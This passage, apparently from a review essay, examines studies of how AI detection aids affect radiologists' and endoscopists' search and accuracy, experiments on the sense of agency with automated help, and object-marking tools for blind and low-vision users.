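The pilot study *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* found the opposite change in chest X-rays. Three radiologists read 180 images, of which 120 contained a single lump in the lung. Simulated software drew a correct box around 96 of the lumps, drew no box in 12 of the other images with lumps, and boxed something else in the last 12. The gaze analysis covered only the images with correct boxes. On these, the radiologists looked at the lump 1.3 seconds sooner, but they read for 4.9 seconds longer and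 their eyes covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. The boxes seem to have encouraged them to check more, although practice could also explain the change because the session with boxes always came first.

The fastest of the three radiologists took about 5 seconds on images with a correct box, while the others took 13 to 15. When the software drew no box, this radiologist found two of the 12 lumps, compared with eight when reading unaided. The other two radiologists found slightly more than they did unaided.

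With the boxes on, the fastest radiologist had a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 81.7%, almost identical to the software's 80% for each. This was still better than reading alone, when the radiologist's sensitivity was about the same but specificity was only 63.3%. A reader can therefore be more accurate with a detector than without it, yet add almost nothing to the detector's own accuracy. The gaze data on correctly marked images did not reveal this, since this radiologist's eyes also covered more of the lungs when boxes were present.

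### Efficiency or neglect

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. A shorter gaze path can mean that the eyes went quickly to the right place or that they skipped places worth checking. Gommers and colleagues favour the first explanation and call the search more efficient.

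The improvement was in a measure that combines performance across many possible thresholds for calling a woman back. At the thresholds the radiologists used, neither sensitivity nor specificity differed reliably, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Reading time hardly changed either, at about 30 seconds per exam. Looking less at the rest of the breast does no harm when the AI has marked the cancer, so an average over all cases can hide any harm when it hasn't.

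In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of 21 people as they watched 29 colonoscopy videos with and without polyp-detection software. With the software on, their eyes travelled less, and they mistook normal bowel lining for a polyp more often. They also reacted no faster, even though the software detected polyps faster than people did. Searching less therefore didn't make them more efficient.

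Troya and colleagues suggest that longer examinations and deskilling might follow. A short test with videos can't show a lasting loss of skill, and the viewers couldn't steer the camera as a doctor would. They may simply have moved their eyes less because they expected the software to point out the next polyp.

A trial in Japan gives stronger evidence that doctors miss things because they look at too narrow an area of the screen. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* reports on 400 patients randomly assigned to colonoscopy with or without gaze guidance. In the guided examinations, an eye tracker played a high tone when the doctor looked towards the edges of the screen and a low tone at other times. Doctors directed 33.7% of their gaze at the edges with guidance and 25.8% without it.

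Doctors found at least one adenoma in 53.3% of patients with guidance and 39.2% without it, in about the same examination time. The improvement came from doctors who had previously looked at the edges less than 26% of the time. The guidance didn't increase detection of advanced adenomas, and the doctors knew which patients were in which group. Still, it raised detection without showing where polyps were, so the doctors did all the searching themselves.

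Doctors who look more widely can still miss adenomas if their eyes move too fast. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* estimates that a doctor's eyes must rest on a small adenoma for at least a tenth of a second to recognise it. A long gaze path could therefore mean that the doctor searched carefully or that their eyes darted about, and a short one could mean that they searched efficiently or neglected to look properly.

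The most useful comparison is of how many targets people find among those the detector left unmarked. If their eyes travel less, they have searched more efficiently if they still find as many of these targets as they do alone, but have neglected part of the image if they find fewer and never looked at the ones they missed. Taib and colleagues' readers found fewer, but we can't tell from an average number of pauses over the whole image whether they looked at the cancers.

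### When a second reader checks the AI

In many breast screening programmes, two people read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) replaced the first reader with an AI in half of the readings. The mammograms came from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers and could accept or delete the first reader's marks or add their own. The researchers randomised whether the first marks came from the AI or a human radiologist, and whether the second reader knew which. Marks from both sources were boxes that looked the same.

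Across human and AI first readers, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and found 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). After Sossavi and colleagues adjusted for whether the first reader had been right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high with an AI first reader as with a human one. They conclude that the radiologists examined the AI's work more critically, contrary to the usual worry about automation bias.

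The AI's errors may have been easier to spot. Second readers removed 63% of its wrong marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, 46% of those on tiny deposits and only 21% of those on benign lumps. A radiologist would seldom mistake a large calcium deposit for cancer, so a wrong mark on one is easy to reject, whoever made it. Comparing only the readings in which the second reader didn't know the source of the marks would help to separate the effect of their quality from that of people's attitudes to AI.

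Knowing who had made the marks appeared to help second readers. They corrected an error in 84 of 440 readings (19.1%) when they knew and in 60 of 440 (13.6%) when they didn't. These are shares of all readings, not of the first readers' errors. The figures also seem to include human first readers, so they are weak evidence that people become more careful when they know they are checking an AI.

Second readers also deleted 13 correct marks on cancers, all of them made by the AI. They knew the source of seven but not of the other six, so prejudice against AI can't explain those six. Overall, 80.8% of decisions were correct when the AI read first and 85.0% when a human did. The AI-first figure was lower because the AI raised many false alarms and second readers corrected only some of them. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that, at the rate of cancer found in ordinary screening, 208 of every 1,000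 women would be called back when the AI reads first, compared with 168 when a human does.

Trainees changed few of their ratings when they were shown an AI's findings afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiology residents to rate 223 breasts unaided. Four weeks later, the residents saw the images again along with the AI's findings and their own earlier ratings. They changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings, moving 125 up and 91 down. Of the breasts that two experts had rated as suspicious, the residents identified 72.0% unaided and 82.3% with the AI's findings.

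This suggests that recording a first answer can help easily swayed people stick to their own judgement. But it may also make them reluctant to accept good advice, as Kunar found with volunteers who saw correct boxes late. The residents had no second session without AI, so some of their changes may have been second thoughts. Cîrlig and colleagues also asked residents why they made each change, and the choices included having overlooked a finding and trusting the AI over their own first judgement. Other researchers could ask this too, because a changed answer alone doesn't show which of these reasons was behind it.

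### How far planted errors distort the results

The AI was wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and in 47% of the cases in Taib and colleagues'. Sánchez concludes that such experiments show that AI errors can mislead radiologists, but not how large the effect would be in practice.

The total harm would be smaller if the AI made fewer errors. If it missed one cancer in ten and radiologists found 32 percentage points fewer of those cancers, they would miss about three more cancers in every hundred. Finding four more of the 90 that the AI marked would offset that loss. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* mentions a study, published a week after Taib and colleagues', in which AI helped general radiologists detect more cancers. The two results are compatible because an AI can help on average and still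 do harm in the cases it gets wrong.

Planted errors may not exaggerate the harm in each of those cases. Frequent errors keep people suspicious, as in the laboratory experiments, but in daily work the AI is right nearly every time it flags nothing. Readers could come to trust it in those cases far more than they would over 60 test cases. Taib and colleagues' readers also had little experience of working with AI.

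The share of cases with cancer also matters. It was two-thirds in Taib and colleagues' study, whereas a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews found about five or six cancers per thousand women. People who expect cancer in most images are probably less willing to accept that an unmarked image is healthy. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* gives some idea of how much reading in a study can differ from reading in ordinary screening. Radiologists who read the images unaided in that study found markedly more of the cancers, but cleared markedly fewer of the healthy cases, than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women.

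A different problem with simulated AI is that researchers choose its mistakes. An implausible suggestion is easy to reject, while a carefully chosen one may be more convincing than anything a real system would produce. Taib and colleagues used real mistakes, but their result still depends on which ones they selected. Without AI, their readers could find 71% of the cancers it missed, so relying on it could greatly reduce how many of these cancers they found. If a hospital's AI missed mainly cancers that its radiologists would also miss, its failure to flag them would do less harm.

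Clauser recommends that hospitals regularly test their AI on images from their own patients, because even experienced radiologists may not notice when a software update makes it worse. Such a test measures only the software, so a hospital would still have to test its radiologists on cancers the AI misses to learn whether they have stopped searching.

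## Experiments that measure the sense of agency

The experiments with clinicians recorded what doctors found and where they looked, but not whether a radiologist who accepts an AI's mark feels the judgement was their own. Psychologists have studied this kind of feeling for over twenty years, mostly in experiments with key presses and tones, and some researchers have applied their methods to people working with automated help.

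### Two ways to measure it

The obvious way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people, after each attempt at a task, to rate how far they agree with a statement such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". *Self-reflection, sense of agency, and underlying neural correlates* points out that people's tendency to credit themselves with good results weakens this method. Help that improves results could therefore raise the ratings without giving anyone more control.

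The other method is indirect and relies on an effect called intentional binding. When people choose to press a key and the press causes a tone, they usually underestimate the delay between the two. Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported this in 2002, and found the reverse when the movement was involuntary. Many researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

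Suppose a man clicks on a target with a mouse, and a beep follows 400 milliseconds later. He guesses that the delay was 370 milliseconds, an error of −30. When software helps him move the pointer, he guesses 410 for the same delay, an error of +10. People judge such short times badly, so experimenters average dozens of guesses in each condition. If the 40-millisecond difference persists, they conclude that he felt less agency with the help. Only the difference counts, because someone who habitually guesses low will have negative errors in every condition.

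An older version of the test uses a small clock whose hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds. People report where the hand was when they pressed a button or heard a beep. *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) used this method and found that a 250-millisecond delay felt like about 207 milliseconds. The clock gives more reliable results than guessing, but it is unsuitable for visual search because people have to watch it.

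### What binding measures

Researchers disagree about what the shorter estimates mean. The usual case for binding as a measure of agency, given in *Human bodies in virtual worlds*, a review of virtual-reality experiments, is that binding weakens or disappears when people's movements are passive or when they only watch an action. But *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014) describes studies that found binding for watched actions too. Other studies found binding when the outcome came more than a second after the action, which seems too long a delay for the brain's predictions about its own movements to explain the effect.

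The main rival explanation is that people judge two events to be closer together in time whenever they think one caused the other. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites a body of research that supports this. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* adds that the early comparisons with involuntary movements had faulty methods, and that where intention had an effect, it was small. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* suggests a middle position, in which controlling when the tone occurs may be enough to produce binding, and binding could still contribute to the sense of agency by making an action and its effect seem closer.

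If the causal explanation of binding is right, people could show binding while they watch a machine do the work, and a short time estimate wouldn't mean they felt they had done it themselves. Binding and agency ratings can also move in opposite directions. According to *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, binding weakens as people learn a task, even though better performance generally goes with higher ratings. An experiment that uses both measures is therefore more informative than one that uses either alone, but most of the experiments on automatic help used only one.

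### Help with pointing

In their second experiment, Coyle and colleagues tested how much help people could receive before their sense of agency declined. The 24 participants moved a mouse pointer from the middle of a screen to the left or right target, of their choice, and clicked on it. They then estimated the delay between the click and the beep that followed. In three of the four conditions, software pulled the pointer towards the nearest target. At the highest level of help, the pointer kept moving even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

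| Level of help | Average error in the estimated delay |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | +9.9 ms |
| High | +4.5 ms |

Binding was about as strong with mild help as with none, but 26 milliseconds weaker with medium help than with mild help. People's comments suggest that they noticed even the mild help, so they didn't keep their sense of agency simply because they were unaware of it. In *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research*, Coyle (2013) stressed that the loss of agency occurred even though the computer had correctly inferred people's intentions and was helping them reach the target they had chosen. Coyle suggested that there may be a tipping point below which a computer can help without reducing people's sense of agency, and called for replication.

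The evidence for a tipping point is thin. The overall test across the four levels only just reached statistical significance, and Coyle and colleagues compared only neighbouring levels. The results for no help and mild help were close, but the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 26 milliseconds either way, so mild help could have caused a loss as large as the one at the next step. A gradual decline could have produced similar averages.

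If the drop is real, the purely causal explanation of binding doesn't easily account for it. The person's own click caused the beep at every level of help, and the help affected only the movement before the click, so binding shouldn't have changed if it depended only on the link between click and beep. Coyle and colleagues didn't collect ratings of control, which would have been a useful second measure.

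### Sharing control of a robot arm

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, used ratings instead. Their 24 participants steered a robot arm towards a small can with a joystick while software steered towards it as well. The arm's direction was a weighted mix of the two commands:

direction = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

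At α = 0 the person steered alone, and at α = 1 the robot did. If the person pushed left while the robot's command was straight ahead, an α of 0.5 sent the arm diagonally, 45 degrees from the direction of the push. The arm moved only while the person used the joystick, which also set the speed. At α = 1, the person therefore controlled only whether the arm moved and how fast.

Participants rated four statements about control at five levels of the arm's autonomy (α). As autonomy rose, all four ratings fell and the arm took more direct paths, so higher ratings went with longer paths (a correlation of 0.52). Collier and colleagues see a possible trade-off between agency and performance. However, autonomy affected both the ratings and the paths, so the correlation doesn't show that performing well makes people feel less in control. Some attempts combined a nearly direct path with ratings above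 the middle of the scale.

The mismatch between command and movement is a more likely cause. Ratings were lower when the arm's direction differed more from the joystick's. This fits the comparator model, a leading theory in which people feel agency when the result of an action matches what they expected. The model may also help explain why more automation raised the sense of agency in several other studies that Collier and colleagues cite. In one of these, Inoue, Takeda and Kimura report that people credit themselves with improvements produced by automatic help even when they know they are being helped.

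In a second part of the experiment, participants could set α with a dial. Their average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54% of attempts and close to 1 in another 20%. They steered entirely by themselves in only 5%. In two-thirds of attempts, they kept the same setting throughout. The dial started at 0.5 each time, which may have drawn people towards that value, so these figures are weak evidence of what they prefer.

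Collier and colleagues also warn against applying their results directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently. They describe an earlier three-week comparison in which people with spinal cord injuries were, on average, more satisfied when they steered a robotic arm themselves than when it was fully autonomous, although autonomy took much less effort. The next section covers what blind and low-vision users say about control.

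### Automatic starts and missed warnings

In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), students played a game in which they earned a little money for each pump of an on-screen balloon, but nothing from a balloon that burst. In the two experiments that measured agency, the computer pumped the balloon and players pressed a key to stop it.

The first of these, with 43 students, varied how the pumping started. Players who could choose both the moment and the key rated their control at 5.1 out of 7 on average. The rating fell to 4.6 when the computer chose the key, 4.1 when it also set the timing, and 3.8 when it started the pumping itself. Players had the same control over their earnings in all four conditions, because earnings depended on when they stopped the pumping. The question asked about control of the inflation, so the lower ratings were partly accurate. Still,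 the experiment shows that ratings can fall by more than a point without any change in players' control over the result.

The second experiment, with 51 students, added a warning that appeared when a balloon was roughly halfway to bursting. Chen and Zhang varied the warning's reliability by sometimes omitting it.

| Chance of a warning | Rated control (1–7) | Pumps per unburst balloon |
|---|---|---|
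| 80% | 3.9 | 37.4 |
| 50% | 3.7 | 34.6 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 32.5 |

Higher automation therefore lowered the sense of agency, and higher reliability raised it. The type of error probably matters. Chen and Zhang discuss a 2023 experiment by Vantrepotte and colleagues that varied false alarms instead, in which people felt more agency when the system was less reliable. Chen and Zhang's explanation is that false alarms force people to think for themselves, while a system that rarely misses lets them predict what will happen.

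If this applies to search, a detector that misses less often would make people feel more in control while giving them less reason to check. It may not apply, because the screen showed participants the chance of a warning before each balloon, whereas people who use a detector seldom know how often it misses.

Chen and Zhang interpret the extra pumps as risk-taking and conclude that a stronger sense of agency encourages it. For the warnings, a simpler explanation is that players learned to predict when a balloon would burst. The warning came 45 to 55% of the way to bursting, so a player who saw it at pump 20 could learn to expect a burst between about pumps 36 and 44, and could safely pump for longer than a player with no warning. The number of burst balloons didn't differ significantly between levels of warning reliability, which suggests that players were better informed rather than more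 reckless. Players also rated their control after each balloon, so a good result may have raised the rating.

### Telling a computer what to do

In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) used both measures to study people giving instructions to a computer. The analysis of the second of their two online experiments included 47 people. Participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a cartoon ghost moved that way to gain or lose points. They chose the direction with an arrow key in one condition, while in the other they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

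The estimates indicated binding between the key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement. Whether people had chosen the direction made no reliable difference to binding, but it made a large difference to their ratings. People who had chosen the direction mostly said they had caused the movement, and people who had pressed the space bar mostly said they hadn't. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers can't rely on an immediate feeling of agency to make people take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions. They suggest adding friction that prompts people to think about it.

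The ratings are easier to interpret than the binding results. The second delay started with the computer's voice, and nobody estimated the whole delay from their own key press to the ghost's movement. The tests for binding also compared errors with zero after a regression removed the effect of the delay's length. The remaining errors normally average about zero across all the data, so if the average for one delay is below zero, the other will tend to be above it. The difference between the two delays is real, but it could partly reflect the fact that one ended with a sound and the other with a movement.

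The ratings suggest that people searching for something may feel more responsible for a find when they named the target themselves than when the software announced it without being asked. This is a guess, because participants in these experiments weren't searching for anything.

### From acting to searching

The experiments with the mouse, the robot arm and the balloons have the same limit. People pointed, steered and pressed keys, but they always knew where the target was or had no target to find. A mark on an image doesn't change a person's movements, so it doesn't create the kind of mismatch that went with low ratings for the robot arm. But the AI that places the mark may take over the judgement of where to look and what counts as a target. A binding test that starts with the person's click could easily miss this, because the person still chooses to click.

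Feeling in control is also different from having control. Coyle and colleagues give examples of people feeling more or less control than they have. People bet more when they start a gamble themselves, although the odds are the same, and people using a Ouija board feel less agency than usual over a pointer they are moving.

People can feel in control, or actually be in control, and still fail to check what the system does. These experiments couldn't have detected such complacency, because they gave people almost no errors to catch. The mouse software pulled towards the target the person had chosen, the robot had the correct can as its target, and the ghost went where the arrow key sent it. Only the balloon warnings failed, and people couldn't have made up for that by watching the balloon more closely.

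*Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes OLIVE, an AI agent that helps players find enemies in a shooting game played in a headset. About 30% of the spaceships in the game are enemies. OLIVE infers from the player's shots which ships they are treating as targets. One version also uses electrical activity in the brain when the player's eyes land on a ship. OLIVE outlines likely enemies in red and draws lines towards those out of view. According to an appendix, the outline directs attention without acting for the player, "preserving agency in the hands of user".

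The researchers asked players about trust, reliance, workload and frustration, but they report no ratings of control and no test of binding. The claim is plausible for the outlines alone, because the player still decides whether to shoot. But OLIVE also helps with aiming. When the player aims within about 20 degrees of an outlined ship, the outline turns green, and pulling the trigger destroys the ship at once. This is similar to the pull on the mouse pointer, which seemed to weaken binding.

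The closest thing to evidence about agency is a frustration rating. Players whose marks were always right, because they came from the game's own record of which ships were enemies, rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 3.2 to 3.5 in the other groups. Li, He and colleagues suggest that help may be disorienting when it adapts without the player's involvement. But only five players with perfect marks rated their frustration, and the difference between them and unaided players could be due to chance.

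Reliance ratings are no substitute either. In an experiment where the type of enemy changed without warning, players' ratings of how much they relied on the version with brain signals to decide where to look rose by about 0.07 points a round on a seven-point scale. They may have learned that its outlines were usually right, or stopped searching for themselves. The main measure, enemies hit per second, can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't show how many unmarked enemies the players overlooked.

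## Studies with people who are blind or have low vision

Radiologists and baggage screeners can do their jobs without a detector. For a person with low vision, finding one jar on a crowded shelf may be slow and tiring, and a blind person may have to feel along the whole shelf or ask someone. A detector can therefore be less accurate and still help them. If it misses 30% of targets, a screener who misses 10% alone would do worse by relying on it completely, but it could help someone who misses 40% alone and save them a lot of effort.

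People with low vision can often check a result by moving closer, magnifying the view or comparing a mark with what they see. Blind people can check some things by touch or smell, but may be unable to check the colour of a shirt or the text on a label without another device or a sighted person.

The studies are small. The largest described here had 20 participants with impaired sight, two had eight, and most involved a single session of a few hours. They are more useful for showing how assistance works and fails than for estimating how much it would help a typical user.

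### Low vision: following a lecturer's pen

A lecturer in a recorded talk may say "this part here" while circling something on a slide. A viewer with low vision hears the words but may not find the circle before the lecturer moves on. In *VeasyGuide*, Sechayk, Pavel and colleagues (2025) looked at 300 presentation videos from five fields and found pointing, marking or sketching in 20 to 50% of them, depending on the field. They then designed a tool of the same name with three people who have low vision, one of whom said, "Not knowing that I even missed something is a frustrating thing."

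The software divides a video into segments of up to a third of a second and looks for changes within each one. It groups changes that are close together in time and place into a single action, then draws a box around the whole area. The box starts to appear about a second and a half before the action, so viewers can look there in time. They can change its colour and border, add a moving effect, or press a key to magnify the area. These settings matter because people's needs conflict. The moving effect helped a woman with a narrow field of view notice the box, but it was uncomfortable for a man who is sensitive to light.

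Eight people with low vision tested VeasyGuide, including two who had helped to design it. They watched short videos with and without the boxes. A sound signalled when to look for each action, and they pressed a key when they thought they had found it. They also watched longer videos, with magnification available in the VeasyGuide condition, and took a six-question quiz after each one.

| | Without VeasyGuide | With VeasyGuide |
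|---|---|---|
| Actions found | 61% | 88% |
| Median time to find an action | 1.38 s | 1.19 s |
| Mean time to find an action | 2.57 s | 1.53 s |
| Quiz score | 83% | 81% |

Only the difference in actions found was statistically significant. The times cover only the actions that people found, so those with VeasyGuide probably include some difficult actions that people would have missed without it, which could hide a real gain in speed. The quiz was also too short to show much. Across all eight people, the total scores differed by one answer, 40 correct out of 48 compared with 39.

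The rise from 61% to 88% is large, but people judged for themselves whether they had found the action, and nobody checked where they were looking. Some may have pressed the key when they saw the large coloured box, which is easier to see than a thin pen stroke. But the task without boxes was easier than ordinary viewing, because it had a sound to alert people that there was something to look for. The benefit at home could therefore be larger or smaller than in the test.

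Without the boxes, four of the eight participants often paused the video to search, and four used magnification, mostly moving around the enlarged picture without any system. With the boxes, nobody paused and only two used magnification. Much of the searching they gave up was guesswork that they had found tiring, and they found more actions with the boxes, whereas a similar drop in a radiologist's searching might be a warning sign. They also rated the task as less mentally demanding, by a median of 1.5 points on a five-point scale.

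Sechayk and colleagues argue that the boxes support agency because they are visible and optional. A sighted viewer who notices the lecturer's pen moving can decide to watch it or keep reading the slide. The box restores that choice for a viewer who would otherwise miss the pen. One participant said of the highlights, "It offloads this difficulty to software." Both descriptions seem right, since the software detects that something has happened and the viewer still decides whether it is worth looking at. Three participants wanted more control, including the ability to move or override the magnified window.

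The argument is plausible, but Sechayk and colleagues didn't collect ratings of control or the time estimates used in laboratory measures of agency. They also didn't test whether people searched better or worse without the boxes afterwards, or what happens when the software fails to mark an action. A viewer who has stopped scanning the slide might miss that action more often than before.

### Several marks in a crowded kitchen

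Systems that mark a target for people with low vision go back at least to CueSee (2016). According to *What to Distinguish and How?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), CueSee offered five kinds of visual cue, including a flashing outline and a line leading to the target. Its developers tested it on a mock grocery shelf, where the products stood in neat rows and only one was marked.

Kitchens are usually cluttered, and a cook may need to notice several things at once. Wu, Li and colleagues built a headset system called SceneGlance that marks many objects and gives the most important ones a different mark. They ranked the objects by importance after interviewing six people with low vision. Knives, scissors, glasses and jars were in the top group, bowls, spoons and forks were in the second, and things like fruit and sponges had no marks.

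Twelve other people with low vision then looked at a kitchen counter with 30 to 33 objects on it for as long as they liked and described it from memory. They did this with their own vision, with a headset that marked all the important objects in the same way, and with SceneGlance. The first object they noticed was from the top group in 21% of trials with their own vision, 45% with identical marks and 79% with SceneGlance.

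However, with either kind of mark, they remembered about 8 or 9 percentage points fewer of the objects, or roughly three fewer per counter. Most of the loss was among the unmarked objects. The marks changed what people looked at first, but didn't reliably improve their memory of where to find the top group, such as knives and glasses.

This resembles the laboratory finding that marks can make sighted people overlook other things, although here people had as much time as they wanted. The headset may also have contributed, since looking through it could make a counter harder to remember even with the marks turned off. Nobody tested this, because people wore the headset only in the two conditions with marks and took it off to use their own vision.

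Some marks also made objects harder to identify. The outlines of two neighbouring glasses merged, and one participant took them for a pitcher. A coloured overlay hid the lid that would have identified a glass container as a jar. Marks like these cover the details that a person with low vision would use to check whether the software is right. Small icons floating above the objects helped people tell them apart, but the icons hid other things and didn't show whether a spoon was in a bowl or beside it.

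On test images of kitchens, the software missed 29% of the objects it should have marked, and 30% of its marks were wrong. It missed glasses and jars more often (39% and 38%), and people had said that transparent objects were among those they found hard to see. A person with low vision is therefore likely to need the marks most for the objects that the software most often misses. The earlier calculation assumed that the person and the detector make independent errors, which looks especially doubtful here.

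### Letting the user select

With selection-based augmentation, a system can mark or enlarge only what the user selects, instead of deciding in advance what is important. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Head, Gaze, or Finger?* that this gives users more control and reduces clutter. They tested how well 20 people with low vision and 18 sighted people could select a real object while wearing a headset. Participants moved a cursor by turning their head, moving their eyes or pointing a finger, and had to hold it on the object for 0.8 seconds. The delay prevents the system from selecting everything the cursor passes over.

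When people with low vision sat in front of a shelf, they moved the cursor to an object fastest with their eyes. Holding it there with their eyes was harder, especially on small objects, so selecting small objects was no faster with the eyes than with the head. Head movements were the steadiest and got the highest ratings from participants, while pointing was the slowest. When people selected a stop sign while walking, using the head took about as long as using the eyes.

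Four participants had lost central vision and looked at things using other parts of the retina. Two of them preferred pointing, and three found pointing easier to control. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that systems should offer several methods. That seems sensible, but four people are too few to establish what people with central vision loss generally prefer. The usual way of aligning the eye tracker didn't work for these four, so a researcher placed the cursor by hand where they could see it. This put gaze selection at a disadvantage.

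Selection gives people control only over objects they have already noticed. The containers on the shelf were easy to see, yellow against a black background, but one participant couldn't complete the walking task with the smaller stop sign because of low visibility. In everyday life, someone who hasn't noticed a glass on the counter can't select it. The students described earlier, who had to click on a suspicious place before seeing a detector's result, had the same problem. Selection suits people who can see that something is there and want to know what it is, but people who don't know where to look need software that marks objects automatically.

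### NavSight: a week outdoors

A user can also select kinds of object in advance. NavSight, a phone app, marks up to 21 kinds of outdoor object, such as kerbs, cars and poles, on the live camera picture. Users choose which kinds to mark and whether to outline, colour or brighten them, and they can darken everything else. In *NavSight in the Wild*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the app to 12 people with low vision, aged 25 to 88, to use on ordinary walks for about a week. The participants filled in a short survey each day and gave an interview at the end.

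Eight of the 12 participants typically rated the app as at least somewhat helpful and at least somewhat safe. One woman panned it across driveways and noticed a car turning in front of her that she said she would otherwise not have seen. Five participants said they felt more confident and independent when walking alone, and one had become more willing to try unfamiliar routes. Nobody reported a fall while using the app.

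People used the app in very different ways. An 88-year-old man thought it unsafe to look at the screen while walking, so he stopped at crossings and obstacles, scanned the scene to check what he had seen, and put the app away again. He opened it 28 times in one 36-minute outing. He rated its accuracy highly but found it of little help, because it usually outlined things he had already noticed. His routine was close to the order that worked best in Kunar's experiments, where people searched first and saw the marks afterwards. Looking first protected him from the app's mistakes, but it also meant the app seldom showed him anything new.

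All 12 participants found errors by comparing the marks with what they could see. They saw marks flicker, spread onto the grass beside the pavement or land on the wrong kind of object. To protect privacy, Wu and colleagues didn't record the camera picture or the software's results, so nobody knows how many errors the participants missed.

The app may have missed many objects. On test images, its software missed 17% of cars and 25% of pedestrians, but 70% of sewer drains and 79% of crosswalks. Even so, every participant's typical rating of its accuracy was at least 3 out of 5. The live app may have done better than this, because it analysed about 25 pictures a second and could mark an object in one picture after missing it in the last. The ratings could also be high because people can't count hazards that neither they nor the app detected.

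Participants minded some errors much less than others. Five sometimes found wrong marks useful because they drew attention to something that could be a hazard. In a shopping mall, the app marked the aisles as pavement, which one woman found helpful. A pedestrian can often glance at a wrongly marked object and walk on, whereas airport staff have to open a bag for each wrong mark they take seriously. The worrying errors were those that hid something. Two people saw the pavement marking continue over a step, which concealed the change in height. The app had not only failed to mark the hazard but also suggested that the ground was safe.

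The app couldn't recognise cracks or cords on the ground, but these sometimes appeared as holes in the colour it used to mark the pavement, and three participants learned to avoid the holes. This method depends on the software outlining the pavement accurately, which it often failed to do in rain or under tree shadows. Rain also made kerbs harder for people to see, so the person and the software again had trouble with the same things.

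Control over the marks also caused problems. One woman added bicycles to her list only after a bicycle had come towards her on a path the day before, and another added pedestrians after nearly walking into some. Two people darkened the background completely, so the screen went black whenever there was nothing to mark, and both thought the app had broken. One of them used it like that for three days. Others formed theories about the app's errors, and two of them believed it worked better with fewer kinds of object selected, so they removed some. If they were wrong, they lost the marks on those objects for no benefit.

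The app also interfered with other ways of staying safe. Eight participants said it divided their attention between the screen and their surroundings, and holding the phone took up a hand that some needed for a cane or a rail. All six who carried a cane kept using it alongside the app, since a cane can detect a step that a coloured overlay has hidden. When sunlight made the screen unreadable, people relied on their cane and their own sight. A week of use is too short to show whether using the app for longer would weaken those skills.

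### Blindness: reaching for something unseen

Blind people can't see a box drawn around a target on a screen, so an object finder for them has to describe the target's location or guide them to it. *NaviSense* (Sridhar, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a phone app that guides the user's hand. The user says something like "Find my coffee cup", and a language model identifies the target from the request. A second model searches the camera image for it, and a depth sensor measures how far away it is. The phone then gives spoken directions and vibrates faster as it gets closer to the object.

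Twelve people with visual impairments used NaviSense to fetch a milk carton, party cups and a box of pasta from a shelf with eight products. They did the same with Be My AI, which describes photographs, and with Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses. The published results don't separate blind participants from those with low vision.

| | Be My AI | Meta glasses | NaviSense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the right object | 86% | 56% | 95% |
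| Time to locate it | 48 s | 21 s | 16 s |
| Time to reach it and pick it up | 16 s | 19 s | 16 s |
| Wrong objects touched (average) | 2.7 | 4.4 | 0.5 |

NaviSense was faster overall than either alternative, but the time to reach for the object didn't differ reliably, which is surprising for an app designed to guide the hand. The clearest benefit of the guidance was that people touched fewer wrong objects, which matters much more on a stove or among wine glasses than on a shelf of groceries.

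Blind people also use touch to check the result. If they reach for pasta and feel a milk carton, they know the software made an error. Touch doesn't help when two packages feel the same. In a separate test on 200 video frames, the software was right 95% of the time, but it mistook penne for rotini. It also missed some partly hidden objects. A user who is told that no dishwasher tablets are in view can't tell whether there are none in the cupboard or a bottle is in the way, and would have to move things around to find out.

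An object finder can leave more of the search to the user. A wearable device could say how far away the target is and give its direction as on a clock face, then describe what is around it if the user asks. The user would plan the route and reach for the object. This takes more thought than following vibrations, and some people would find the descriptions too long. But the extra information helps a blind person check the directions. If the device says the fan is beside a desk and the user's cane then touches a desk, the user has some evidence that the directions are right. With vibrations alone, the user has no such evidence until their hand reaches the object.

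Both designs let users name the target. That makes silence easier to interpret, as discussed earlier, but users find only what they thought to ask for. A description of the table, by contrast, might mention a plate of biscuits they hadn't asked about.

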